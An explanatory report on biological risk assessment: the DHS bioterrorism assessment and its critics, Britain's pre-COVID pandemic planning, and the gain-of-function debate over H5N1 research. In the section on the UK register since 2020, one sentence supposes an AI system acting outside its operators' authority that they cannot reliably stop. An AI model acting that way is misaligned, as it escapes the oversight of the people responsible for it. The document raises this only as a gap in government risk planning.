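Biological attacks have been too rare to estimate the probabilities from past cases, so DHS asked specialists for their estimates, a method called expert elicitation. Briefing slides that DHS (2008) later published describe how it estimated which agents terrorists would choose. Experts from the intelligence agencies roughly ranked the agents by how likely terrorists were to choose them, based mainly on "familiarity". Battelle scored the same agents on how easy they were to acquire, how lethal they were and how stable they were.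 The analysts raised the intelligence score to the power of 0.6 and Battelle's to the power of 0.4, then multiplied the two. Doubling the intelligence score therefore raised the result by 52 percent, compared with 32 percent for doubling Battelle's.

Three of the 28 agents accounted for about 80 percent of the probability of selection. The committee wanted DHS to print these probabilities next to the ranking. Without them, a reader could not tell whether an agent ranked high because it was especially deadly or because the experts expected terrorists to pick it.

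The experts gave ranges as well as single figures to show how unsure they were. A computer drew 500 sets of probabilities from these ranges and recalculated the tree for each set. The final chart showed each agent's average expected deaths, with a low and a high estimate. DHS normalised these figures by dividing each one by the total for all 28 agents, so the averages added up to 1 and the chart had no units. The results were classified, so the committee could publish only a sample chart with invented data.

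### The committee's objections

The clearest mathematical error concerned repeated attacks. If a terrorist group succeeds once and has a probability *p* of succeeding each further time before the authorities stop it, the expected number of attacks is 1/(1 − *p*), which is 10 when *p* is 0.9. DHS had used 1 + *p*/(1 + *p*)², which gives 1.25. After the committee pointed out the error, Battelle proposed 1 + *p*/(1 − *p*)², which gives 91. The committee also doubted that the correct formula would help, because the first attack would change almost every other probability in the tree.

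The National Research Council committee found the assessment too detailed for the evidence behind it. DHS used a model of contagion that sorts people into those who are susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered, and the committee thought nobody had the data the model needed for the agents on the list. It also considered the experts' ranges unnecessary for calculating expected deaths. If an expert thinks a probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, the expected deaths are the same as if the expert had said 0.4.

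The committee was concerned that normalisation hid changes in total risk. In its example, a cheap new alarm for biological agents cut expected deaths from every agent to a third, but the figures on the chart did not change because each agent's share of the total stayed the same. The chart also looked the same whether an attack was likely or almost impossible, so officials could not use it to compare biodefence with a programme against measles or tuberculosis. The committee also wanted DHS to count economic and agricultural losses, and suggested using the DALY and the QALY from public health.

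Finally, a ranking of dangers does not show officials which defenses to buy. One cheap measure might work against several agents in the middle of the list and save more lives than an expensive vaccine against the agent at the top. The National Research Council wanted a tool that officials could run quickly to compare such options, but the software was slow and only its creators could operate it.

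### The intelligent adversary

The committee called the way the assessment modelled terrorists a fundamental problem. The experts had assigned fixed probabilities to terrorists' decisions, as an engineer would to a storm or a broken valve. But terrorists can see which defences a government has built and plan around them. The committee argued that the analysis should produce the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action, rather than take it from experts at the start. In the 2006 model, discovering that an agent was far deadlier than anyone had thought would not have changed the estimated probability of a terrorist choosing it.

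In an invented example, terrorists choose agent A with a probability of 0.6 and agent B with a probability of 0.4. An attack with A would kill 10,000 people and an attack with B would kill 8,000. The expected deaths from an attack are 6,000 from A plus 3,200 from B, or 9,200.

The government now buys a vaccine that cuts A's toll to 1,000. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected deaths fall to 3,800, with 600 from A and 3,200 from B. If the terrorists learn of the vaccine and switch to B, the toll is 8,000, and the vaccine saves 1,200 lives instead of 5,400.

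Suppose the vaccine costs $100 million and the chance of an attack while it remains usable is 1 percent. The vaccine saves an expected 54 lives, at about $1.9 million each, if the probabilities are fixed, but only 12, at about $8.3 million each, if the terrorists switch. In the second case, a health economist who relied on the fixed probabilities would overestimate the vaccine's cost-effectiveness more than fourfold.

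Switching can also change which defence is better. Suppose the government could spend the same money on a treatment that halves deaths from both agents.

| Purchase | Expected deaths in an attack, fixed probabilities | Deaths if the attacker picks the deadlier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| Vaccine against A | 3,800 | 8,000 |
| Treatment for both | 4,600 | 5,000 |

The vaccine looks better than the treatment only if the attacker does not respond. A defence can even increase expected deaths. Suppose B would kill 12,000 people and terrorists had favoured A only because they knew it better. The expected toll would be 10,800 before the vaccine, and would rise to 12,000 if the vaccine drove them all to B.

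Parnell and colleagues, all members of the committee, illustrated the problem with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that experts using this method would have given a tiny probability to Al Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as a target and aeroplanes as weapons, so the risk would have seemed insignificant. This criticism of event trees is only partly fair, because a small probability for one route does not understate the total risk if the analysts add up all the other routes correctly. But experts may rate a plan as unlikely because nobody has tried it, even though the lack of defences against it is what attracts an attacker.

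The committee unanimously recommended that DHS not use the assessment "as a basis for decision making" until it had corrected the faults. It also advised against extending the method to chemical and radioactive weapons, and told DHS to appoint an independent panel of senior experts to oversee the corrections.

### The department's rebuttal

DHS (2008) wrote its rebuttal after seeing a draft of the report that January. It accepted much of the advice but not the conclusion. According to DHS, the same committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in an interim report a year earlier. The committee said it changed its mind after receiving the full assessment. DHS replied that it had records of copies going to the chairman and another key member in October 2006, before the interim report came out.

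DHS said the intelligence analysts had factored terrorists' goals and decision-making into their probabilities. It recalled that committee member Stephen Pollock had agreed at a meeting that analysts could factor these into their estimates. The formula for choosing agents partly supports DHS, since lethality was part of Battelle's score. But an estimate that reflects current defences goes out of date when the government buys a new vaccine.

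Two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, conceded as much in a note DHS had commissioned, writing that experts must reassess the probabilities after each new defence, but they still defended event trees as a starting point. They also polled seven prominent specialists, five of whom agreed that the technique was useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about relying on it alone, but wanted to supplement it with other methods rather than replace it. The specialists did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment, so their answers support event trees in general more than DHS's use of them.

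DHS admitted one mathematical error, in the formula for repeated attacks, and said it had no effect on the results. The formula multiplied the frequency of attacks, so normalisation, the division by the total that the committee disliked, would cancel the error if it changed every agent's total in the same proportion. It may not have done so exactly, because the tree allowed the chance of further attacks to vary with the kind of terrorist group, and different groups could favour different targets and agents. DHS calculated that even without normalisation, the error would have changed the risk by a factor of two, not ten.

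The rebuttal was more damaging on the disease models. DHS said the committee had mistakenly reviewed a proposal for the 2008 assessment, and that the 2006 assessment had used the contagion model for only six of the 28 agents, with figures drawn from more than 2,800 articles. DHS also complained that the draft repeated, without credit, passages from an email by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who was not on the committee and had heard only part of one presentation. The final report kept the criticism of the contagion model. Parnell and colleagues gave anthrax as an example of an agent without enough data to use the model, although DHS said anthrax was not one of the six.

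DHS defended normalisation by saying its customers had asked for it. An official from the White House Homeland Security Council had told the committee that relative rankings were useful, and Pollock had helped DHS improve them for 2008. DHS also said that removing the normalisation would take "a push of a button". These answers are reasonable if officials only want to divide a fixed biodefence budget among agents, but they do not help decide how large the budget should be, the question public health critics had been asking since the smallpox campaign.

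The committee and DHS disagreed about the experts' ranges partly because they were addressing different questions. The committee was right that the average is enough to calculate expected deaths, but leaders also need to know how uncertain that average is, as DHS argued. Otherwise they might treat a ranking from 1 to 28 as settled when many of the places could easily be reversed.

DHS also said the committee had almost ignored a second, simpler analysis, which scored agents on several criteria and agreed with 75 to 80 percent of the main ranking. This is somewhat reassuring, although the two analyses could have agreed because they relied on similar expert judgments. The department had already added indirect economic losses to the 2008 assessment. It was less sure about adding DALYs and QALYs because, as far as it knew, nobody had measured how much psychological and social harm a biological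 attack would do.

Outsiders cannot fully settle the dispute because the assessment is classified. DHS pointed out that even the scientists who peer-reviewed the committee's report had to rely on the committee's description of the assessment.

### Models in which the attacker chooses

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a later chapter of the review, proposed three alternatives. One was a decision tree, in which analysts still assign probabilities to chance events, such as whether the police discover a plot, but the model selects the option with the greatest expected damage wherever the terrorist has a choice. In the example above, it selects A before the vaccine and B afterwards.

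Another model adds the government's decisions. The government buys defences, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack, and the government then limits the harm with whatever it has bought. A computer searches for the purchase that leads to the fewest deaths, assuming the attacker responds with the deadliest attack available. In the example, that purchase is the treatment, which results in 5,000 deaths, compared with 8,000 for the vaccine.

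The committee also described a game-theory model for cases where the death tolls are uncertain. Analysts draw many possible tolls at random, solve the game for each draw and count how often each choice is best. This prevents them from overlooking a threat almost as bad as the worst one.

These methods also have weaknesses, and the committee said that any one of them might not be enough alone. The game model could not yet select a whole set of defences, and nobody knew how long it would take to run on a realistic problem. The committee suggested testing the scenarios through red teaming, in which people play the terrorists. Red teaming is fairly cheap and can reveal plans that officials have missed, but it does not show how to divide money between defences.

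DHS objected that the proposed models amounted to worst-case planning. The models assumed that terrorists knew which attack would kill the most people, even though the US government could not always predict this after a decade of work. Terrorists would choose an attack based on how many deaths they expected, and DHS doubted that intelligence agencies could find that out. The committee agreed that its model of government purchases was "very conservative", but thought good managers should prepare for the worst attack.

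DHS was probably right that few terrorists would find the deadliest plan. But in the example, a small response by the attacker would change the decision. With the vaccine, expected deaths are 1,000 plus 7,000 times the probability that the attacker chooses B. With the treatment, they are 4,600 if the attacker's preferences do not change. The vaccine is therefore worse if the probability of B rises from 40 percent to more than about 51 percent. The attacker needs to know only that A has become less promising, not the exact death tolls.

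Switching may also make an attack harder. If terrorists know less about B and only half of their attempts with it succeed, the expected death toll after the vaccine is 4,000 instead of 8,000. A model that includes only the deaths from a successful attack would leave out this benefit.

Whether a government should keep a defence secret also depends on what the attacker knows. If nobody outside the government knows about the vaccine, a terrorist seeking the most deaths still chooses A and kills 1,000 people instead of 8,000. The committee recommended secrecy for defences that would change the attacker's choice. But large purchases are hard to hide, and hospital staff cannot practise using a vaccine that is kept secret from them.

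The alternatives leave one problem from the original assessment unsolved. The committee advised DHS to stop estimating how often terrorists would attempt an attack. That may be sensible when the estimate is little better than a guess, and RAND later chose not to centre its own assessment of catastrophic threats on probabilities. But without that estimate, the models compare defences only on the assumption that an attack happens. They can rank the treatment above the vaccine without showing whether either would save more lives than the same money spent on a disease that is already killing people.

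### Why pathogens are easier to predict

Natural pathogens adapt too. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and vaccinating against one strain can help another spread. After the United States began vaccinating children against seven types of pneumococcus in 2000, some other types became more common, although severe pneumococcal disease in children still fell sharply.

This resembles the switch from A to B, but it happens through natural selection. A bacterium gains no advantage from evading a vaccine until people receive it, whereas a terrorist can change plans after reading that the government has ordered one. Epidemiologists can also watch resistant or replacement strains spread and adjust a vaccine or treatment in response. Past outbreaks therefore remain useful evidence about future ones, even if the estimates need regular revision. A terrorist group may switch only once, in secret,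 and the attack could be the first evidence of the change.

### What became of the assessment

In October 2008 the Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions of the assessment (*Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, 2008). It kept the assessment and planned to explore models of how attackers make decisions. Parnell and colleagues thought that none of the changes in the 2008 edition would change their judgment of the method.

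Two years later, the National Academies' wider *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) supported continued attempts to estimate such risks. It said that careful, well-documented estimates were still valuable when historical data were scarce, and recommended using expert judgment and game theory where appropriate. But it also warned that officials who leave specialised work to contractors can lose the skill to judge it, and discussed the bioterrorism assessment in that context.

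By 2012 DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at 12 plans for responding to such attacks. The assessments had directly informed two plans and indirectly informed seven. That is a modest return on work meant to guide decisions, although the assessments may also have influenced research and purchases that these plans did not cover.

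In another report, GAO found that DHS and the health department worked together on these assessments but had no written procedures for it. GAO later recorded that DHS responded in September 2013 with a strategy for involving other departments in what it by then called its Terrorism Risk Assessments. It is unclear whether DHS still ranks biological agents this way in 2026, or whether its current models allow the attacker to respond.

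## Britain's worst-case pandemic planning before COVID-19

The US bioterrorism assessment ranked biological agents only against one another, and its results were secret. The British system compares pandemics with floods, power cuts, terrorist attacks and other emergencies, and the government has published a version of the results since 2008. From 2005 until COVID-19 arrived, officials consistently named pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, the retired judge Heather Hallett (2024) concluded that the country was nevertheless ill prepared.

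### The grid and the reasonable worst case

Before COVID-19, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, compiled Britain's national risk assessments. Until 2019 it produced two, both classified. The National Risk Assessment covered emergencies at home over five years, and the National Security Risk Assessment covered wider threats over 20 years. The secretariat then merged them under the second name. The National Risk Register is the public version.

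Officials score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then plot it on a grid. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a likelihood of 1 now means a chance below 0.2 percent, 4 means 5 to 25 percent, and 5 means anything higher. Impact runs from minor to catastrophic and covers deaths, economic damage and the loss of essential services. The grid is easy to read, but its bands are so wide that a risk with a 25 percent chance can share a square with one that has a 5 percent chance, even if its expected deaths are five times as high.

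The department responsible for each risk writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for it. Officials discard the highly implausible versions of the event and describe the worst of what remains. They also leave some risks out altogether, and in 2019 they excluded any with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next one to two years. Their guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, also listed a lack of evidence as a reason not to assess a risk.

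Planners are supposed to use the worst-case scenario to test their arrangements, but people easily mistake it for a forecast. Deirdre Hine raised this worry in 2010 after reviewing the response to swine flu, which was much milder than the planners' worst case.

The scenario also makes it hard to estimate the value of preparing. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, an official told him that the chance of a pandemic was 3 percent in any year and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 expected deaths a year. This is far too high, because the 3 percent is based on all three influenza pandemics of the 20th century, whatever their severity, while the 750,000 applies only to a very severe one. The 2015 public register, quoted in Avian Flu Diary (2015), gave a range of 20,000 to 750,000 deaths. At the lower figure, the expected toll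 is 600 a year.

Suppose a programme cut expected deaths by a tenth, and each death averted saved ten healthy years worth £25,000 each, the lower end of the range NICE uses for medicines. The programme would be worth up to about £560 million a year at the higher toll and £15 million at the lower one. Public health economists would therefore want to know the probabilities of pandemics of different severities, which a single worst-case scenario does not include.

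### Two scenarios with a gap between them

The assessments contained two scenarios for infectious disease in people. One was pandemic influenza, and the other was a new disease of some other kind. Hallett gives these figures:

| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | New infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Half the population ill, 750,000 deaths | 2,000 ill, 200 deaths |
| 2016 | Half the population ill, 750,000 deaths | 2,000 to 10,000 ill, 101 to 1,000 deaths |
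| 2019 | Half the population ill, 820,000 deaths | 2,000 ill, 200 deaths |

By May 2023, doctors in the UK had recorded COVID-19 on about 227,000 death certificates. That is more than 1,100 times the toll in the 2019 scenario for a new disease, which was meant to cover coronaviruses, and a little over a quarter of the toll in the influenza scenario. The influenza scenario assumed no countermeasures, while lockdowns and vaccines prevented many deaths from COVID-19, so those two tolls are not directly comparable. In March 2020, modellers at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the virus. The influenza scenario was therefore roughly the right size, but the new-disease scenario was far too small.

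The health department based its scenario for a new disease on SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. In February 2013 its Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens said that another outbreak of a new disease was likely, but that it could not otherwise estimate the likelihood or impact. Officials needed figures for the risk grid, so they assumed an outbreak on the scale of SARS, with 200 deaths.

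In 2019, officials also assumed that basic contact tracing would bring a new disease under control, but they left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effect was hard to predict. The low figure was therefore based on a successful response and the high figure on no response at all. Comparing the two made influenza look like the only virus able to cause a pandemic. Nobody had written a scenario for a coronavirus that spread too fast for the existing contact tracers but that a much larger system might have contained.

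SARS and its relative MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could jump to humans and kill, so Hallett rejected several witnesses' description of COVID-19 as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. She accepted that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, but she criticised planners for treating it as a stand-in for all the others.

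### Planning for the deaths

The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, in the worst case, 2.5 percent of those would die. In a population of 67 million, that is about 837,500 deaths. Local services were to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. The strategy assumed that stopping the virus would almost certainly be impossible, and it called for healthy people to carry on with their lives as far as they could.

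This made some sense for influenza, because people who catch it usually infect others within a few days and contact tracers struggle to keep up. But officials had not seriously examined whether a slower virus could be stopped, or what it would cost to try.

Hancock told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. He is probably right, although he had an interest in blaming a policy he had inherited and had been in charge of for 18 months when the pandemic began. An influenza plan that included mass testing and isolation would have helped against COVID-19, whereas a coronavirus plan that only managed the casualties would not have. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed. He thought officials should have given more thought to stopping a pandemic but also needed a plan in case everything else failed.

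Two exercises in 2016 came close to exposing the problem. Exercise Alice, held in February, simulated a MERS outbreak that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases, with 650 contacts. The participants asked how South Korea had dealt with MERS the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They listed 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and some were never finished. In early 2020, South Korea and Taiwan expanded testing quickly and isolated people who might be infectious. The body representing English councils did not learn of Exercise Alice until 2022.

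Over three days in October, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which rehearsed an influenza pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The scenario began in the seventh week of the outbreak, too late for participants to practise stopping the virus. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic.

In February 2017, at its last meeting, a committee of ministers asked officials to consider more radical ways of controlling transmission. Officials set up a board to do this work, but the board left it out of its plan and concentrated on matters such as social care, staff absence and the handling of bodies.

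### Why nobody challenged the plan

Scientific advisers might have noticed the gap, but the government rarely asked them to look for it. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the committee that advised on respiratory viruses, told the Inquiry that ministers and officials filled its agendas with tasks, leaving little time to think about anything unexpected. Peter Horby, who later chaired the committee, said nobody expected its members to go beyond the questions they were given. The committee on vaccines was never asked about pandemics other than influenza, as far as its chairman knew.

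Jonathan Van-Tam, an earlier chairman of the respiratory committee, defended the arrangement. He thought an advisory committee should answer the questions put to it, and that departments should choose those questions more carefully. Whitty preferred to let advisers spend about a fifth of their time on questions nobody had asked. Hallett agreed with Whitty. Van-Tam's system seems unlikely to have worked here, because the officials asking the questions had overlooked the risk themselves.

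Many witnesses blamed groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Two rejected the idea, including the historian and expert witness Claas Kirchhelle. Hallett thought groupthink was part of the cause, but said the word by itself only describes an outcome. The committees' narrow instructions are a more useful explanation, since a government can change them.

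### What the high ranking achieved

Officials can point to results from putting influenza at the top of the register. The government had stockpiled antiviral drugs and protective equipment, and had drafted an influenza bill that became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. After the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, the health service in England also set up specialist centres for dangerous airborne infections, a programme Hallett counted as a success.

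These preparations had limits. The four new airborne centres routinely had eight beds between them. The stockpile held no gowns, although in June 2019 advisers had recommended buying them. Antiviral drugs for influenza do not work against a coronavirus. The board meant to correct the faults found by Exercise Cygnus did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when the government moved many of its emergency planners to prepare for an abrupt exit from the European Union.

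Placing pandemics on the risk grid did not give anyone a budget or a deadline. The health department was responsible for pandemics, but it could not order the Home Office to screen travellers or the Treasury to plan support for people who had to stay at home. Outside rankings were no more help. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the UK second overall, behind the United States, and first for responding rapidly to an outbreak.

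Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended planning around a few scenarios. She said that no government could prepare for everything and that her staff could not have written many versions of each disaster. She argued that it was better to build capabilities that could be adapted. This is sensible in principle, and several of the scientists who criticised the old plans also wanted flexible capabilities. But the government had not built large-scale testing and contact tracing, which would have been the most adaptable capability.

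Hallett put the pandemic's cost to the government at more than £376 billion and argued that failing to prepare would cost vastly more than preparing. How much to spend also depends on how likely such a pandemic is and how much preparation would reduce its cost. If a pandemic that expensive had a 3 percent chance of happening each year, the expected cost would be about £11 billion a year. Preparations that reduced that cost by a tenth would be worth about £1.1 billion a year, before counting any lives saved. Nobody knows whether better planning would have reduced the cost of COVID-19 by a tenth, a half or hardly at all.

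### The Lords' case for unlikely disasters

In December 2021, a House of Lords committee on risk planning published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. It argued that the government neglected unlikely but enormously harmful disasters because its assessments looked only about two years ahead and favoured emergencies that seemed probable. The committee also found the process too secretive and centralised, and called for a new office for preparedness under a government chief risk officer.

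This complaint applies better to the rule for leaving risks out than to pandemic influenza, which the government thought fairly likely and ranked first. Under that rule, officials would have excluded a disaster that would kill all 67 million people in the UK if its chance were just below the 2019 cut-off of 1 in 100,000. The expected toll of such a disaster is almost 670 deaths. That is more than three times the toll of the 2019 scenario for a new disease, which officials would have assessed, even if that outbreak were certain to happen.

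The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method for the government in 2021, advised against setting priorities mainly by likelihood, because officials often cannot estimate it with confidence. Hallett agreed. Their advice would stop planners from dismissing a danger because of a guess about its likelihood, though ignoring likelihood altogether would have the usual drawbacks of worst-case planning. Congress ordered a US assessment of catastrophic risks in 2022.

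### The assessment since 2020

The government now judges natural and accidental risks over five years and malicious ones over two, because an attacker's plans can change quickly. The five-year horizon partly restores the National Risk Assessment's old practice. It can also raise a risk's likelihood score from 3 to 4, since a 3 percent chance each year is about 14 percent over five years. In its 2026 register, published in July, the government gave a pandemic a likelihood score of 4 (5 to 25 percent) and rated its impact as catastrophic.

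The pandemic in the scenario no longer has to be influenza. In the 2022 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has also released, the cause was an unspecified new pathogen. But the figures have hardly changed. The new *Pandemic preparedness strategy* from the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) cites a worst case from the 2025 register of 840,000 deaths and 1.34 million people in hospital. The 2011 strategy's upper assumptions give almost exactly the same figures for a population of 67 million. The scenario still leaves out any attempt to stop the disease.

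More has changed outside the main register. The department now plans for diseases that spread by several routes, including through the air and by insects and other living carriers. In June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency, which in 2021 took over much of the work of preparing for outbreaks, published a separate set of scenarios in its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026). According to Pulse Today, a magazine for family doctors, these include hypothetical events such as an influenza pandemic and a novel coronavirus. They also include an ordinary public health problem with cases to count, a rise in measles as fewer children are vaccinated.

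The register groups biological attacks with chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks and divides the group into three risks, so biological attacks have no likelihood rating of their own. The Business Continuity Institute, a professional body for emergency planners, noted in *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) that large-scale attacks of this kind were rated catastrophic but less likely than a pandemic. The 2026 grid shows the same pattern. Part of the difference could come from the time horizons, which are five years for a natural pandemic and two years for an attack. If each had a 2 percent chance per year, the pandemic would have a nearly 10 percent chance over its five years and score 4, while the attack would have about a 4 percent chance over its two years and score 3.

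The government classes the evolving impact of artificial intelligence as a chronic risk, like climate change or resistance to antibiotics, and assesses it outside the grid in the Chronic Risks Analysis. Officials who write scenarios for sudden emergencies must also consider how AI could make such emergencies worse, for instance by automating cyberattacks. The government defines chronic risks as long-term challenges that do their damage gradually, so this approach is a poor fit for a sudden loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot reliably stop it.

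## The dispute over research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams of virologists wrote papers describing how they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread more easily between mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both studies. The work was meant to help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain before it caused a pandemic, but critics feared that the altered virus could cause one if it escaped or somebody copied it.

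Scientists call this gain-of-function research, because the altered organism gains a new ability. The term also covers plenty of harmless work, but the dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen more contagious, more deadly or harder to treat.

### The H5N1 papers

In the early 2000s H5N1 influenza killed more than 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams studied the virus, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, they wanted to find genetic changes that would let it spread among mammals, so that surveillance laboratories could watch for them. Fouchier's team produced a virus that travelled through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for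 people in influenza studies.

Fouchier sent his paper to Science and Kawaoka sent his to Nature. The editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, to review both papers. Its 25 voting members come from fields that include microbiology, public health, law enforcement and national security. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after scientists had submitted them to a journal. The board nevertheless asked the journals to withhold details that it feared would help somebody build a weapon.

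In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* records that they defended the safety and importance of the work at the time and did not declare the pause over until a year later.

The board reversed its position that March after seeing revised papers and hearing more from the scientists. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper, and recommended publishing Fouchier's over several members' objections. The journals published both later that year.

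The board had few good options by then. Surveillance laboratories can only look for mutations they know about, but a government that sends a list of mutations to laboratories around the world cannot reliably keep it from an attacker or take it back. A decision before the experiments began would have left more choices open. In 2012 and 2014 the US government introduced policies that required funding agencies, and then universities, to look in advance for "dual use research of concern", meaning research that somebody could readily misuse.

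### The 2014 funding pause

Accidents became as much of a worry as misuse. In the summer of 2014 the CDC disclosed that its staff might have been in contact with live anthrax, and that one of its laboratories had shipped an influenza sample contaminated with H5N1. Scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus, which was not one of the two sites officially allowed to keep the virus. None of these mistakes started an outbreak, but they happened in government laboratories that were supposed to set the standard for safety.

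That October the health department paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS, MERS and similar viruses. The department asked the advisory board to recommend a policy, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board needed to know how likely such research was to cause a pandemic.

### Estimating the risk of an accident

In 2014, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who had worked on the Dark Winter smallpox exercise, published an estimate of the expected deaths from running one laboratory for one year. They multiplied the chance that a worker would be infected in the laboratory that year by the chance that the infection would start a pandemic and by the number of people the pandemic would kill.

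Fouchier replied with a much lower estimate. The figures below are invented, but they show how the same multiplication can produce such different answers.

| | Ordinary laboratory, low | Ordinary laboratory, high | Laboratory with extra precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of infecting a worker each year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that the infection starts a pandemic | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1,000 |
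| Deaths in the pandemic | 20 million | 100 million | 20 million |
| Expected deaths each year | 1,000 | 200,000 | 0.02 |

The high estimate of the risk from an ordinary laboratory is 200 times the low one, even though no single input differs by more than a factor of ten. The estimate for the laboratory with extra precautions is 50,000 times lower than the low estimate for an ordinary one, because the chance of infection is 1,000 times lower and the chance of spread is 50 times lower. The number of deaths used in both estimates is the same.

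Fouchier's disagreement with Lipsitch and Inglesby was also mainly about infection and spread. They estimated the chance of infection from accident records at high-containment laboratories. He argued that these records were a poor guide to the risk in his own laboratory, where staff worked with more protective equipment and had been offered vaccines against H5N1. He also argued that an infected worker there could be isolated and given antiviral drugs before infecting anyone else.

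He had a point about the records, which combine laboratories of different quality working on different pathogens. But a very low figure usually depends on multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards. If five safeguards each fail independently one time in ten, all five fail together one time in 100,000. Suppose, though, once in 1,000 years somebody mislabels a tube and the staff skip all five because they think the virus is harmless. The true risk is then at least 1 in 1,000 a year, however good the safeguards are. The CDC's contaminated sample was this kind of mistake, because the recipients thought they had a milder bird flu.

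A laboratory's own record cannot settle the question, just as a century without a catastrophe cannot show how likely one is. Twenty years without an infection would be unsurprising at either level of risk. Combining the records of many laboratories would provide more evidence, but Fouchier objected that other laboratories were not like his.

The total risk also depends on how many laboratories do the work. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) argued that even a moderately sized research programme would pose substantial risks to human life. In the low column of the table, one laboratory has a 1 in 20,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. At that rate, twenty laboratories working for ten years would have about a 1 percent chance of starting one, with 200,000 expected deaths.

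### The Gryphon assessment

NIH commissioned a risk and benefit assessment for the advisory board from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which delivered its report in 2016. The report mostly compared altered influenza, SARS and MERS viruses with natural strains that laboratories were already handling. Such comparisons show how much danger an experiment adds but not the size of the original danger. Gryphon preferred them partly because nobody had good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, a gap that was also the weak point in the argument between Fouchier and his critics.

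Gryphon concluded that many alterations would add little to the risk of an accident causing a pandemic, but that a few could add a lot, such as those that made a dangerous virus more transmissible or helped it get past existing immunity. It also considered deliberate misuse, including theft, sabotage and the use of information in published papers. Much of what an attacker could learn from the influenza work was already public by then, so withholding further papers would have achieved less than it might have in 2011.

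Gryphon found that some benefits would be hard to get in other ways. For example, manufacturers need vaccine strains that grow well, and researchers had adapted the SARS virus to mice so that they could test drugs and vaccines. Safer methods could at least partly serve other purposes, including answering some of the basic questions about how viruses spread.

In *The Fauci factor*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson complains that nobody ever weighed the risks of this research against its benefits. This is partly fair as a criticism of the Gryphon report, which assessed the two separately and left the judgment to the board. Risks and benefits are hard to compare here because the risk of an accident can be expressed in expected deaths, while nobody knows how many lives a better understanding of bird flu will save. The report still usefully separated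 the few experiments that might greatly increase the danger from the many that would not.

The board recommended resuming the funding once the government had a system for reviewing the riskiest proposals. The health department lifted the pause in December 2017.

### What the experiments add to public health

Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's infectious disease institute, defended the research in 2012. In a passage Wain-Hobson quotes, he wrote that the benefits outweighed the risks and that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature than from a laboratory.

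The risk of natural pandemics can justify this research only if the research makes them less likely or less deadly. A British official put the chance of a pandemic at 3 percent a year. In the low column of the table, one laboratory's chance of starting one is 600 times smaller. If a laboratory pandemic and a natural one would kill the same number of people, the laboratory's work prevents more deaths than it causes once it cuts expected deaths from natural pandemics by more than one part in 600. In the high column, the laboratory has a 1 in 500 chance of starting a pandemic each year, and its work would have to cut those deaths by a fifteenth, which seems a lot to expect from one laboratory.

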